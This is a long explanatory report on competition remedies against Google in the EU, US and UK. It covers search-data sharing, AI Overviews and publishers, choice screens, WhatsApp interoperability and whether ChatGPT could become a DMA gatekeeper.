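Mehta allowed the payments to continue partly because companies such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, depend on them. The rise of generative AI also made him cautious. He found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new search engine had entered the market, but wrote that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers", according to MLex. AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google, which traditional search engines had lacked for many years. He preferred to stop Google from shutting them out and otherwise leave competition to the market.

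ChatGPT has since become a very large search service, but the PPC Land (2026) report on the July decisions cites research that still puts Google's share of the EU search market at about 90%. Both can be true if people ask chatbots new kinds of questions and keep using Google for the old ones.

### The technical committee and the appeals

A committee of five experts, paid for by Google and with access to its source code, will supervise the American remedies. It has been slow to start. The court appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but negotiations over their contracts lasted until the end of March. They proposed the other two members on 1 May, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026).

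By then no company had qualified for the data. The government expected access to begin in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest". The user data could take longer than the list of pages, because the government must first decide on privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. In October Google told the court that the government's plans for implementing the remedies went beyond the judge's order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports. No competitor appears to have received any data by early December.

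Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the 2024 ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government and the states want tougher remedies. The states say that without them Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. If the court overturns the 2024 ruling, Google will no longer have a duty to share its search data in the United States.

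### Comparing the two remedies

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Individual searches, in daily batches | Data behind two ranking systems, at least twice |
| List of indexed pages | No | Yes |
| Live search results | No | Yes, up to 40% of queries in the first year |
| Limits on paid defaults | Not part of the decision | One year per agreement |
| Recipients | Search engines and chatbots with web search, with at least 50,000 monthly EU users | Search, search advertising and AI companies that plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising |
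| Duration | Up to five years per recipient, while Google Search remains designated | Six years from February 2026, with five-year syndication licences |
| Earliest start | January 2027 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

Europe offers much better user data because the supply is daily, which lets a search engine keep up with new products and new words. The American data arrives only occasionally and will slowly go out of date. However, the American remedy covers more of what a new search engine needs, since a start-up can fill the gaps in its results with Google's while it builds its own index. The American judgment also does not explicitly ban training general-purpose AI models on the data, though the licence must limit the data's use to search, search advertising and AI products that serve users.

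The DMA was meant to be faster than antitrust, and it was, but both remedies will begin at about the same time. The US government sued in October 2020 and had to prove that Google broke the law. The Commission did not have to prove a violation, but it spent almost two years on talks after the duty took effect before opening formal proceedings.

The two remedies may also affect steering differently. A user who switches to an American newcomer may still get Google's own ranking for up to four in ten queries. A European recipient has to produce its own ranking, but Google's choices can still influence it because people tend to click on the results Google puts at the top. An engine that simply learned from those clicks would come to resemble Google. The European data includes each result's position on the page, so engineers can partly correct for this if they want to rank results differently.

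## AI answers in Google Search and the publishers they draw on

Google's search data can help a competitor rank web pages, but on many searches people no longer need to look at the ranking. Google's AI writes summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of the results page. AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search that answers each question in writing. Someone who asks whether a heat pump suits an old house may read Google's paragraph and never open the consumer group's test it draws on.

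Of everything at issue in these cases, Google's AI summaries come closest to steering the information people receive. Google already decides the order of other people's pages in a list of results, and in a summary it also decides which of their findings to repeat and how to phrase them.

### How Google writes an answer

Google's crawler, a program that copies web pages, fills the index that ordinary search depends on. The AI features use the same pages for training and grounding. In training, a model learns facts and patterns from the text and can then answer questions without the pages. In grounding, the system searches for pages relevant to a user's question, and the model writes its reply from them and links to some of them. For a question about a heat pump, the system may run separate searches on running costs, noise and subsidies and combine the results.

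An AI answer in Google Search may draw on pages other than those at the top of the ordinary results. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) regulates Google Search under a digital markets law passed in 2024. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* point out that ranking inside AI features may be technically distinct from the ranking of other results. Google therefore selects pages and then selects statements from them.

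### Why publishers could not refuse

Until 2026, publishers had no good way to keep their text out of AI Overviews. The Google-Extended setting kept pages out of the training of Google's other AI products, but it did not cover AI Overviews, which Google treated as part of search. Publishers could forbid Google to show any extract from their pages. This kept the text out of the summaries but left a bare link in the results, which fewer people are likely to click. Or they could block Google's crawler and disappear from Google altogether.

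Other AI developers lack this leverage over publishers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without losing visitors from Google, so OpenAI has to offer something in return for access, such as money. Google gets the same articles because newspapers need its search traffic.

### How many clicks publishers lose

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew repeated each search in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, and 18% did.

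| After a Google search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew compared searches that produced a summary with searches that did not, but the two groups also differed in the kinds of questions asked. Of searches beginning with a word such as "who" or "why", 60% produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Many people who ask a short factual question would not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Pew also reran the searches weeks later, so some users had not seen the summary it recorded, though random errors of this kind would make the measured difference too small. An experiment that hid the summaries from a random half of users would separate their effect from that of the question.

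Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. It said it still sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had not seen a significant drop in overall traffic.

Google and the publishers may both be right about their own figures. If summaries caused the whole difference in click rates, a results page with a summary sent about 9% of visitors to a website instead of 15%, a fall of 40%. Fewer than one search in five had a summary, so Google's total traffic to websites would have fallen by only about 7%. But a site that relies on questions such as "why is my heat pump noisy" would have lost roughly a quarter of its visitors from Google, because most such searches had summaries. As Google shows summaries on more searches, the overall loss would move closer to that site's loss.

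France may provide better evidence. Google launched AI Overviews there only on 22 July 2026, later than in most neighbouring countries, so researchers can compare French sites' traffic before and after the launch, and compare it with traffic elsewhere. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishers' associations have already sent the European Commission evidence from the launch.

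For steering, the 1% figure matters more than the lost traffic, because it shows that almost nobody opened the sources to check the summaries against them. The median summary was only 67 words long. Most summaries cited at least three sources, and the mix resembled that of ordinary results. News sites made up 5% of the sources in both, while government sites had a larger share in the summaries. Google had not replaced the open web with a narrow set of favoured sites.

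### What the self-preferencing decision covers

When the European Commission fined Google €460 million in July 2026 for favouring its own services, it did not rule on AI Overviews or AI Mode. The 153-page European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) concerns services such as flight search, maps, sports results and translation. However, the Commission's reasoning could extend to AI answers. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* sets out a test with three parts:

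1. Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

A feature counts as distinct if it lets people do more than search, such as filter and compare flights or play solitaire on the results page. It is also distinct if Google fills it with content from suppliers it chooses instead of the open web, as it does with licensed sports data. Services are similar if they perform similar tasks, even if users would not switch between them.

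Google's main defence would fit an AI Overview even better. The DMA defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers, so Google argued that its boxes were search results in another form. The Commission accepted that search results can take any format but said that a feature should be judged by what it does. By that standard, a plain summary of crawled pages about heat pumps looks like part of a search engine, and the self-preferencing ban would probably not apply to it. AI Mode looks much more like a distinct service if it compares installers by price and books one.

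The sourcing rule could, oddly, bring AI Overviews under the ban if Google paid publishers for licences and then wrote its answers mainly from their articles. The answers would then no longer come from the open web.

Google had 60 days to comply, until around 21 September. The European Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that talks would continue. They appear not to have reached an agreement by early December. The Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU's €890m Google DMA fine*, wants the ban to cover both features. Google (2025) complained that it had already made more than 40 submissions on how to comply with the ranking rule, and that the regulator's demands kept changing.

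### The European cases about publishers

The Commission opened a separate case under Article 102 on 9 December 2025 to examine the use of publishers' articles. According to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers' AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*, it is investigating whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether Google's privileged access to their material disadvantages other AI developers.

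The first of these is an exploitation claim, which European law allows and American law does not. The second is an exclusion claim, and the difference between Google's crawler and OpenAI's supports it. If Google alone can use a newspaper's articles without permission, it can give better answers than a competitor whose model is just as good.

The Commission is still investigating and, as of early December, does not appear to have issued formal charges. In June 2026 Google announced a control that lets publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features. The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the control, due back on 28 August, and their replies may decide whether the Commission considers it sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). French newspapers also filed a complaint in August asking their national competition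 authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

In November 2025, the Commission opened a further case under the DMA, about ordinary search ranking. Some newspapers earn money from pages supplied by commercial partners, such as lists of discount codes. Google demotes many of these pages under its "site reputation abuse" policy because it believes the partners are exploiting the newspaper's good ranking. Publishers reply that the policy takes away a legitimate source of income. Both descriptions are accurate for some pages. The Commission aimed to finish within twelve months but does not appear to have issued a final decision.

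### The British rules

The UK has gone further on AI answers than the EU. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose rules written for Google alone, called conduct requirements. Like the DMA's duties, these rules apply without proof that the company broke the law.

The first relevant requirement, described in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dates from 3 June. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, inside and outside search, and may not rank those pages lower in ordinary results as a consequence. It must also tell publishers how users engage with their material in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, partly so that readers can check the answers. The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer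 the control for individual pages, according to the publishers' association PPA.

The second requirement, on fair ranking, takes effect on 17 December and covers unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* forbids Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with it, has other contracts with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as others' equivalent services. It may depart from this last duty for up to six months while testing a new feature.

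Publishers can keep their pages out of the Gemini assistant too, but the fair-ranking rule applies only to search. In response to the CMA's consultation, OpenAttribution pointed out that the designation excludes Gemini, and that AI Mode could become so similar to Gemini that it also falls outside the rule. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, objected that the proposed rules would do little to help competing search engines because they did not open up distribution or data (KGI, 2026).

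### What happens when a publisher opts out

Publishers are no longer forced to take part under the new control, but it may not bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws its guide to heat pumps, Google can write the summary from other guides. The summary still appears above the newspaper's link, and the newspaper loses the few clicks it received as a cited source. Opting out most helps a publisher with information that nobody else has, though other sites may repeat that information.

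Publishers would have more bargaining power if they all withdrew together, but such an agreement between competitors could break competition law. The CMA expects the control to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. It says it will bring forward work on further measures, if needed, to ensure a "fair exchange of value".

Opting out could also make the answers worse. If the consumer group and the best newspapers withdraw while a boiler manufacturer leaves its blog available, Google will have less independent material to summarise. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were already the most common sources in Pew's data. But if publishers cannot earn a living from their articles, every assistant will eventually have fewer good articles to draw on. Paying publishers would avoid both problems, so regulators have good reason to treat the opt-out control as a first step.

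### The American lawsuits

American publishers have so far lost in court. Judge Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google's search monopoly was unlawful, dismissed a suit by two newspaper publishers in March 2026. On 30 September he dismissed two more suits, one by the education company Chegg and one by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*.

Penske's central claim was that Google coerced it into "reciprocal dealing" by sending it readers only if it supplied material for AI answers. It also alleged that Google engaged in tying and unlawfully maintained a monopoly, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*. But Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Mehta found the publishers had only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic, not an agreement.

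At a hearing in August, the judge said that the publishers' situation "seems really unfair" (Montti, 2026, *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"*). But unfairness to a supplier does not by itself violate section 2 of the Sherman Act.

Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, argues that the judge rejected only these theories. She proposes a case based on monopsony, or market power as a buyer. On this view, Google is the dominant buyer of publishers' articles, which it gets in exchange for search traffic, so it can take more from publishers while giving less back. The theory describes the problem better than reciprocal dealing does, but no court has tested it against AI Overviews, and Singh thinks the government is better placed than publishers to bring such a case.

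### Equal treatment when there is one answer

These cases protect both the services that compete with Google's and the control publishers have over their work. A rule on fair ranking may not protect the reader of an AI answer, because a list can rank ten pages but an answer of 67 words has to leave most of them out. The answer can also take one fact from a page and ignore the rest.

The British rule deals with this by applying to sources, as some of Google's possible choices about the heat pump show.

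| Google's choice | Does the fair-ranking rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Citing its own comparison service ahead of an equivalent one | Yes |
| Leaving out a website because it does not advertise with Google | Yes |
| Placing the AI answer above the unpaid links | Yes |
| Placing a paid advertisement for an installer near the top | No |
| Giving the purchase price but not the running costs | No |
| Citing a page about subsidies without mentioning the subsidy | No |

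Equal treatment means that every page competes for a place in the answer under the same criteria. An auditor could test this by running thousands of searches and comparing how often Google cites similar pages from advertisers and from other companies. But the CMA dropped its plan for an initial independent audit. Its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) instead requires Google to explain how it will prevent discrimination in its AI features and then report on its compliance. The CMA also declined to define "objective" criteria, although several respondents had asked for standards that outsiders could check.

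Google's placement of the answer is harder to judge. Pew's figures show that people stop searching more often after seeing a summary. Google could cite this to argue that it puts the summary first because users find it most useful, but the figures don't show whether those people left satisfied, misinformed or unwilling to scroll.

The Commission's July decision suggests a different meaning, equal prominence. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing its own services' advantage. For AI answers, it might show other companies' summaries beside its own, or move its summary down among the links. Showing two summaries would limit steering more than any rule about sources, because readers could see where the answers differ. But it would also bring back the problem of ranking, since Google would have to choose which companies to show and whose answer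 comes first.

A third possibility would be to require AI answers to give each side of a question a fair share of space. That would address slant directly, but someone would have to decide what the sides are and how much space each deserves. This might be manageable for a question about heat pumps, but on immigration or abortion it would give a regulator, or Google under a regulator's supervision, the kind of influence that people fear from the platforms. Neither the British rules nor the DMA includes such a requirement.

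Other laws cover some of the content of AI answers. PPC Land reports that a court in Frankfurt dismissed a surgeon's claim over an AI Overview but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information in one. That helps when a summary gets a fact wrong, but a summary that tells a householder heat pumps cost more than boilers, without mentioning the subsidy, contains nothing false.

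## How users responded to choice screens and linked messaging apps

Someone who distrusts Google's answers can use another search engine, and regulators have long tried to make switching easier. The orders on WhatsApp, Android and search data are too recent to show whether users move once a platform opens to competitors. Two older remedies have had more time. These are choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine or browser from a list, and the DMA's duty to connect competing messaging apps to WhatsApp and Messenger.

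### How a choice screen works

A choice screen asks users to pick a default service that would otherwise be preset. Anyone setting up a new Android phone in the EU has to select a search engine from a list, according to Google's page about the DMA. In the version introduced in 2020, Android then put the chosen engine in the search box on the home screen, made it the default in Chrome and prompted the user to download the engine's app.

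A choice screen helps competitors if many people use Google only because it came with the phone. It does much less if they prefer Google, or if they have never tried anything else and pick the one name they recognise.

The European Commission first used a choice screen as a remedy in 2010, when it made Microsoft ask Windows users to choose a browser. Vasquez Duque writes in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) that competition specialists merely assumed for more than ten years that this had worked, and that European authorities reused the idea on that basis. He estimates that choice screens, including those under the DMA, typically shift less than 2% of the market.

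### Russia, the EU and Turkey

A choice screen in Russia got better results. In 2017, after an antitrust dispute with its Russian rival Yandex, Google began asking Android users there to choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Phones already in use showed the question after an update, and new phones showed it at first launch. Yandex was already well known, with around 50% of Russian searches across all devices, a few points more than Google, according to Fortune's *Google Is Suggesting Other Search Engines for Russian Android Users* (2017).

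The EU's choice screens grew out of the 2018 Android case. The Commission objected to the pre-installation of Google Search and Chrome, found that Google's contracts had held back alternative versions of Android, and fined the company €4.34 billion. Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) reports that the General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue-sharing agreements in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal and rejected its argument that the conduct was objectively justified.

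Google introduced a choice screen after talks with the Commission, which did not impose one, and the design kept changing. From April 2019, Google's app store offered Android users extra search and browser apps on top of those already installed. From March 2020, people setting up a new device chose from four search engines. Google auctioned the three places beside its own, and a winner paid Google each time a user selected it. Competitors such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia complained that the auction favoured whichever company made the most money from each user. Since September 2021, the places have been free and the screen has listed up to twelve search engines, with the five most popular at the top.

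Turkey's competition authority made Google rewrite its contracts so that phone makers could give the default position and the home-screen search box to another company. It did not require a choice screen, and it accepted the new contracts in January 2020.

*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares Google's market share in the three places with its share in countries that had no remedy, which separates the effect of each remedy from worldwide trends.

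| | Russia | EU and neighbours | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the search engine | The user, from three names | The user, from four names and later twelve | The phone maker |
| Which Android devices | Existing and new | New only | New only |
| Fall in Google's share | Over 10 percentage points | Under 1 percentage point | Over 10 percentage points |

So the case with a fine of over €4 billion barely moved users, while Russia had fined Google the equivalent of about €7 million.

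Limiting the European screen to new devices explains some of the difference, but not most of it. In a 2023 draft, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that showing the screen on every Android device would have lowered Google's share by about 3 percentage points, and that always including the strongest local competitor would have had about the same effect. The rest probably depends on who the competitor was. Russians knew Yandex and many already used it, while most Europeans had no alternative they knew as well. In Turkey, Yandex had the money and the motive to compete for the default position, so many of the people who switched probably never chose to. Some of Google's power there passed to phone makers and Yandex.

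### The DMA's screens of 2024

Since March 2024, the DMA has required choice screens for browsers as well as search engines, and on iPhones as well as Android. Apple's first browser screen was poor enough that the Commission investigated it, closing the case in April 2025 after Apple changed the design.

Browser makers soon reported large gains. Aloha, a small browser from Cyprus, said its EU users rose by 250% in March 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *EU tech law leads to surge in independent browsers* (2024). The European Commission cites Opera, which reported 164% growth in new EU users on iPhones. But a browser with 0.2% of the market that grows by 250% still has only 0.7%, and a rise in new users does not show how many stay.

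The best measurement so far is in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, in which Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared Firefox use in the EU with use elsewhere. They estimate that, from 15 months after the EU rules took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rules. They attribute the larger increase on iPhones to Apple showing the screens on phones already in use as well as new ones, whereas Android showed them mostly on new phones. This explanation fits the Russian experience. Firefox also had more Android users to begin with, so the same gain in users would be a smaller percentage increase there.

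Akesson and colleagues disclose that two of them work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data, although Mozilla's post *Six Million Selections Later* calls the researchers independent. The comparison with other countries still makes their result much more informative than a company's count of new users. Mozilla also claims that people who pick Firefox from a choice screen are five times as likely to keep it. This is weaker evidence, because those people may already have wanted Firefox more.

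A doubling of Firefox's use on iPhones is consistent with the small market effect that Vasquez Duque found, because so few iPhone owners used Firefox to begin with. The increase makes no difference to the average iPhone owner, but it may determine whether a mobile browser is worth developing for Mozilla.

These gains are also limited to the EU. In July 2026 a Swiss regulator said that Google gave Android users in Switzerland fewer search options than those in the EU, as Euronews' *Google faces probe for giving Swiss users fewer options than in the EU* (2026) reports.

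### Paying people to try Bing

Market shares do not reveal whether people stay with Google because they like it or because they don't know what else is available. The researchers who estimated how little Google's data would help Bing also ran an experiment on this question. In spring 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited Americans who searched on a computer and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, almost all had been using Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to different groups, including these:

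- **Active choice:** They asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- **Two-week trial:** They offered people money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose again. At $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing after the payment ended.
- **Changed default:** They offered people $10 to use Bing for two days and did not remind them to switch back. Of the 81% who accepted, almost half were still using Bing two months later.

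Roughly one in five people offered the $10 trial ended up choosing Bing, compared with about one in eighty of those who simply had to choose. Two-thirds of those who stayed by choice said Bing was better than they had expected. In the changed-default group, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Another part of the experiment, closer to steering, reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page for half the people in the $10 trial, without telling them. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, though the true effect might be as large as 9 points. If people put up with reversed results, they seem unlikely to leave because of a slant they cannot see. This weakens the argument that a company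 will treat its search engine's users well for fear of losing them.

The researchers then used these results to build a model and estimate how several remedies would change Bing's share of American desktop search. The last column shows what each remedy would be worth to an average user.

| Remedy | Bing's share | Value to a user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | About 12% | Small gain |
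| Bing as the default in every browser | About 50% | $73 loss |
| Bing as the default at first, with a choice screen later | About 26% | Almost no change |

Making Bing the default would end Google's dominance of the market, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like less. A delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because people choose after they have tried Bing, though no regulator appears to have used one. If people knew exactly how good both engines were and always acted on it, Bing would have about 24% of the market, which suggests that most people prefer Google, but fewer than now use it.

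The participants were younger and better educated than the American public, and they were paid to answer surveys. Changing a default may also be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, so any bias from these ties would not all favor the same company.

### Lessons for AI assistants

A choice screen for AI assistants would probably favour the assistants people already know. ChatGPT is about as familiar to many Europeans as Yandex was to Russians, so it could gain a good deal, while a small assistant such as Luzia might gain as little as most search engines did from earlier screens. The DMA provides for such screens, but only after the Commission has designated a virtual assistant.

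Defaults are likely to matter even more. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of search users never reconsider the engine they started with. If people treat assistants the same way, about a third of Android users will keep whichever assistant answers the voice command on their new phone, however well the Commission's decision on Android works. Phone makers can still sell that default position, and a competitor that obtains it can win users quickly, as happened in Turkey.

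In *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, Hovenkamp (2024) argues that a dominant platform's defaults usually harm consumers, but that a smaller company's defaults can encourage entry and investment. He therefore doubts that abolishing defaults through mandatory choice screens is wise. The American one-year limit on Google's default agreements fits his argument better, because it lets phone makers offer the default position to another company each year.

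The experiment also suggests that trying a product influences people's choices more than seeing its name. Letting ChatGPT back into WhatsApp might therefore win it more users than a place on a choice screen, provided that people find it in the app. A regulator could go further and make an unfamiliar assistant the default for a few weeks. But the regulator would then be deciding whose answers people read first, and users could lose a lot if the assistant was much worse than the one it replaced.

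Allcott and colleagues found that the effort of switching search engines hardly mattered once people were paying attention. This may not be true of AI assistants, because an assistant that has stored two years of conversations about someone's house, health and work is harder to leave than a search engine.

### Taking personal data elsewhere

Data portability is meant to make switching easier, and the tools cover more than search histories. Apple now lets people move their bookmarks, passwords and browsing history from Safari to another browser on the same iPhone. Apple and Google have also been building a tool to transfer messages, photos and other apps' data between their phones, and released a test version in December 2025.

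Few people seem to have used their data-export rights under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission reported in April 2026 that "thousands of end users" had downloaded their data and that about 40 outside companies had connected to the gatekeepers' systems. A service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify for the DMA, so thousands of people across all the platforms is a tiny share. One of the connected companies, Fabric, turns a person's exported data into background information that they can give to an AI assistant. That could help a new assistant personalize its answers from the start.

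But the DMA's right covers only designated services. People can use it to move their Google searches to a new assistant, but not their ChatGPT conversations. For those, they have to rely on the narrower right in the GDPR or on whatever export tool OpenAI offers.

### Connecting other apps to WhatsApp

People who want to switch messaging apps are mainly held back because their contacts use the old one. Article 7 of the DMA is supposed to remove this obstacle by letting competing apps exchange messages.

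Meta has to publish a "reference offer" with the technical details and terms, and any other messaging service can then ask to connect. It published the offer for WhatsApp in March 2024 and the one for Messenger that November, and added group chats to both in September 2025. It has until September 2027 to add voice and video calls. Connecting is optional for other services, and WhatsApp users have to switch the feature on before someone with another app can message them.

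Security specialists objected to linking messaging apps while legislators were still negotiating the DMA. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. If two apps encrypt messages differently, the simplest way to link them is a server that decrypts each message and re-encrypts it in the other app's format. Whoever runs that server, or breaks into it, can read every message that passes through it.

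The DMA rules this out by requiring connected services to preserve the level of security that Meta gives its own users. The technical answer is for both apps to use the same encryption method. Meta asks partners to use the Signal protocol, on which WhatsApp's encryption is based, or to show that their own method is as secure. If Anna writes from another app to Ben on WhatsApp, the message travels as follows:

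1. Anna's app obtains a public key for Ben's phone, which can lock messages but cannot unlock them.
2. Her phone locks the message before sending it.
3. The two companies' servers pass the locked message on to Ben.
4. Ben's phone unlocks it with a private key that never leaves the phone.

This answers the objection about reading messages in transit, but other security risks remain. Anna's app relies on the key being Ben's, and a false key would let someone else read the message. Meta cannot check what the other app does with messages once they are on Anna's phone. Both companies can also learn who wrote to whom and when, even though neither can read the text in transit.

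### Who joined and who stayed out

Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. BirdyChat is part of a set of office tools, and Haiket turns spoken messages into text as the user talks. The European Commission concludes that there is demand for interoperability. The launches show that at least two companies wanted it, and several established services have expressed interest without connecting. However, the Commission gives no number of users and accepts that it is too soon to judge the effect.

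Signal and Threema, which compete with WhatsApp on privacy, have refused to link with it. Signal is designed to keep as little information as possible about who talks to whom, but its users would give some of that information to Meta whenever they wrote to someone on WhatsApp. Telegram does not encrypt its ordinary chats end to end, so it would have to change them to meet WhatsApp's standard.

Large services may also have a commercial reason not to link with WhatsApp. Fewer people would install Telegram, for example, if they could message its users from WhatsApp. Messaging apps are free and many people already keep two or three on their phones, so linking them saves less trouble than it would if each app cost money. The start-ups have more to gain from a link because hardly anyone's friends use their apps yet. Adding calls may make linked apps more attractive, but until then someone who leaves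 WhatsApp for BirdyChat can't call their friends on WhatsApp.

### Social networks

The DMA required the Commission to consider whether the same duty should apply to social networks, so that a person on one network could follow and reply to people on another. An outside contractor examined the technology, interviewed companies and civil-society groups, and surveyed consumers in all 27 member states. The study, finished in December 2025, found that connecting social networks was possible but more complicated than connecting messaging apps, and that demand was limited among both users and businesses.

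In its April 2026 review, the European Commission decided that it was too early to extend the duty, partly because of these findings and partly because Article 7 had not applied to messaging for long enough. The short period is a sensible reason to wait, since the evidence consisted of two start-ups that had been connected for less than six months. The findings are less conclusive, because people may struggle to say whether they want something they have never used, just as Bing's new users had not expected to like Bing.

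The consumers in the survey were more interested in vertical interoperability, which would let an outside company offer a service such as content moderation inside an existing network. It is also more relevant to steering, because the same access could let users choose who ranks their feed. The companies and groups the contractor interviewed were less sure what people would use it for. The Commission's next full review of the DMA is not due until 2029.

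## ChatGPT and the limits of the gatekeeper rules

The European Commission has not designated ChatGPT as a core platform service, so the DMA's duties on data portability, ranking, defaults and interoperability do not bind OpenAI. In the cases so far, OpenAI has been a challenger seeking access to other companies' platforms. But if ChatGPT replaces Google as the place where people ask about elections, illnesses and heat pumps, OpenAI will gain much of Google's power to steer them without most of Google's legal duties.

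### OpenAI and the DMA's thresholds

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the figures that normally make a company a gatekeeper. It has to pass three tests:

1. The company had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
2. One of its core platform services has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
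3. The service reached both of those user figures in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. Whether ChatGPT qualifies depends partly on what kind of service it is.

| Test | As a search engine | As a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Passes on market value | Passes on market value |
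| 45 million end users | Passes | Passes |
| 10,000 business users | Almost certainly passes | Unclear |
| Enough users for three years | Not before the end of 2027 | Unclear, perhaps sooner |

OpenAI's turnover is below the threshold, at about $3.7 billion worldwide in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025. But investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, more than five times the valuation threshold. It also has more than enough end users. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The figure had risen to 159.1 million by August 2026.

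Business users are harder to count. Under the DMA's annex, a search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites are in its index, so any engine that covers the whole web will meet the threshold. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who make a service available through it, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for the EU.

The three-year test is the main obstacle. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature at the end of October 2024, so as a search engine ChatGPT cannot have three full years above the threshold until the end of 2027. As a virtual assistant it might meet the test sooner, because all its users would count, but that depends on how many Europeans and developers were using it in 2024.

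The Commission can still act earlier. It can open a market investigation and designate a company that misses the thresholds, based on evidence such as its market position, its data advantages and how hard it is for users to leave. In that case the Commission has to show that the company is a gatekeeper, whereas a company that meets the thresholds has to show that it is not.

### Search engine or virtual assistant

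The DMA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web. Under the July decision on Google's search data, chatbots with search functions can qualify as search engines, as Search Engine Journal notes. The Commission would struggle to justify treating ChatGPT as a search engine when deciding who can receive Google's data but not when deciding who has duties under the DMA.

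The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes questions or tasks and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Legislators wrote this with Siri and Alexa in mind. ChatGPT meets this definition when it books a hotel through another company's app, but not when it drafts a letter. As assistants carry out more tasks, the definition will fit them better.

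OpenAI's obligations would depend partly on whether ChatGPT is classified as a virtual assistant or a search engine. The ban on self-preferencing applies to both. If ChatGPT is classified as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to give outside services the same access to its features as OpenAI's own services have. If it is classified as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share its search data with competing engines. The article on search data does not appear to exclude other gatekeepers, so Google could request this data from ChatGPT, its strongest challenger.

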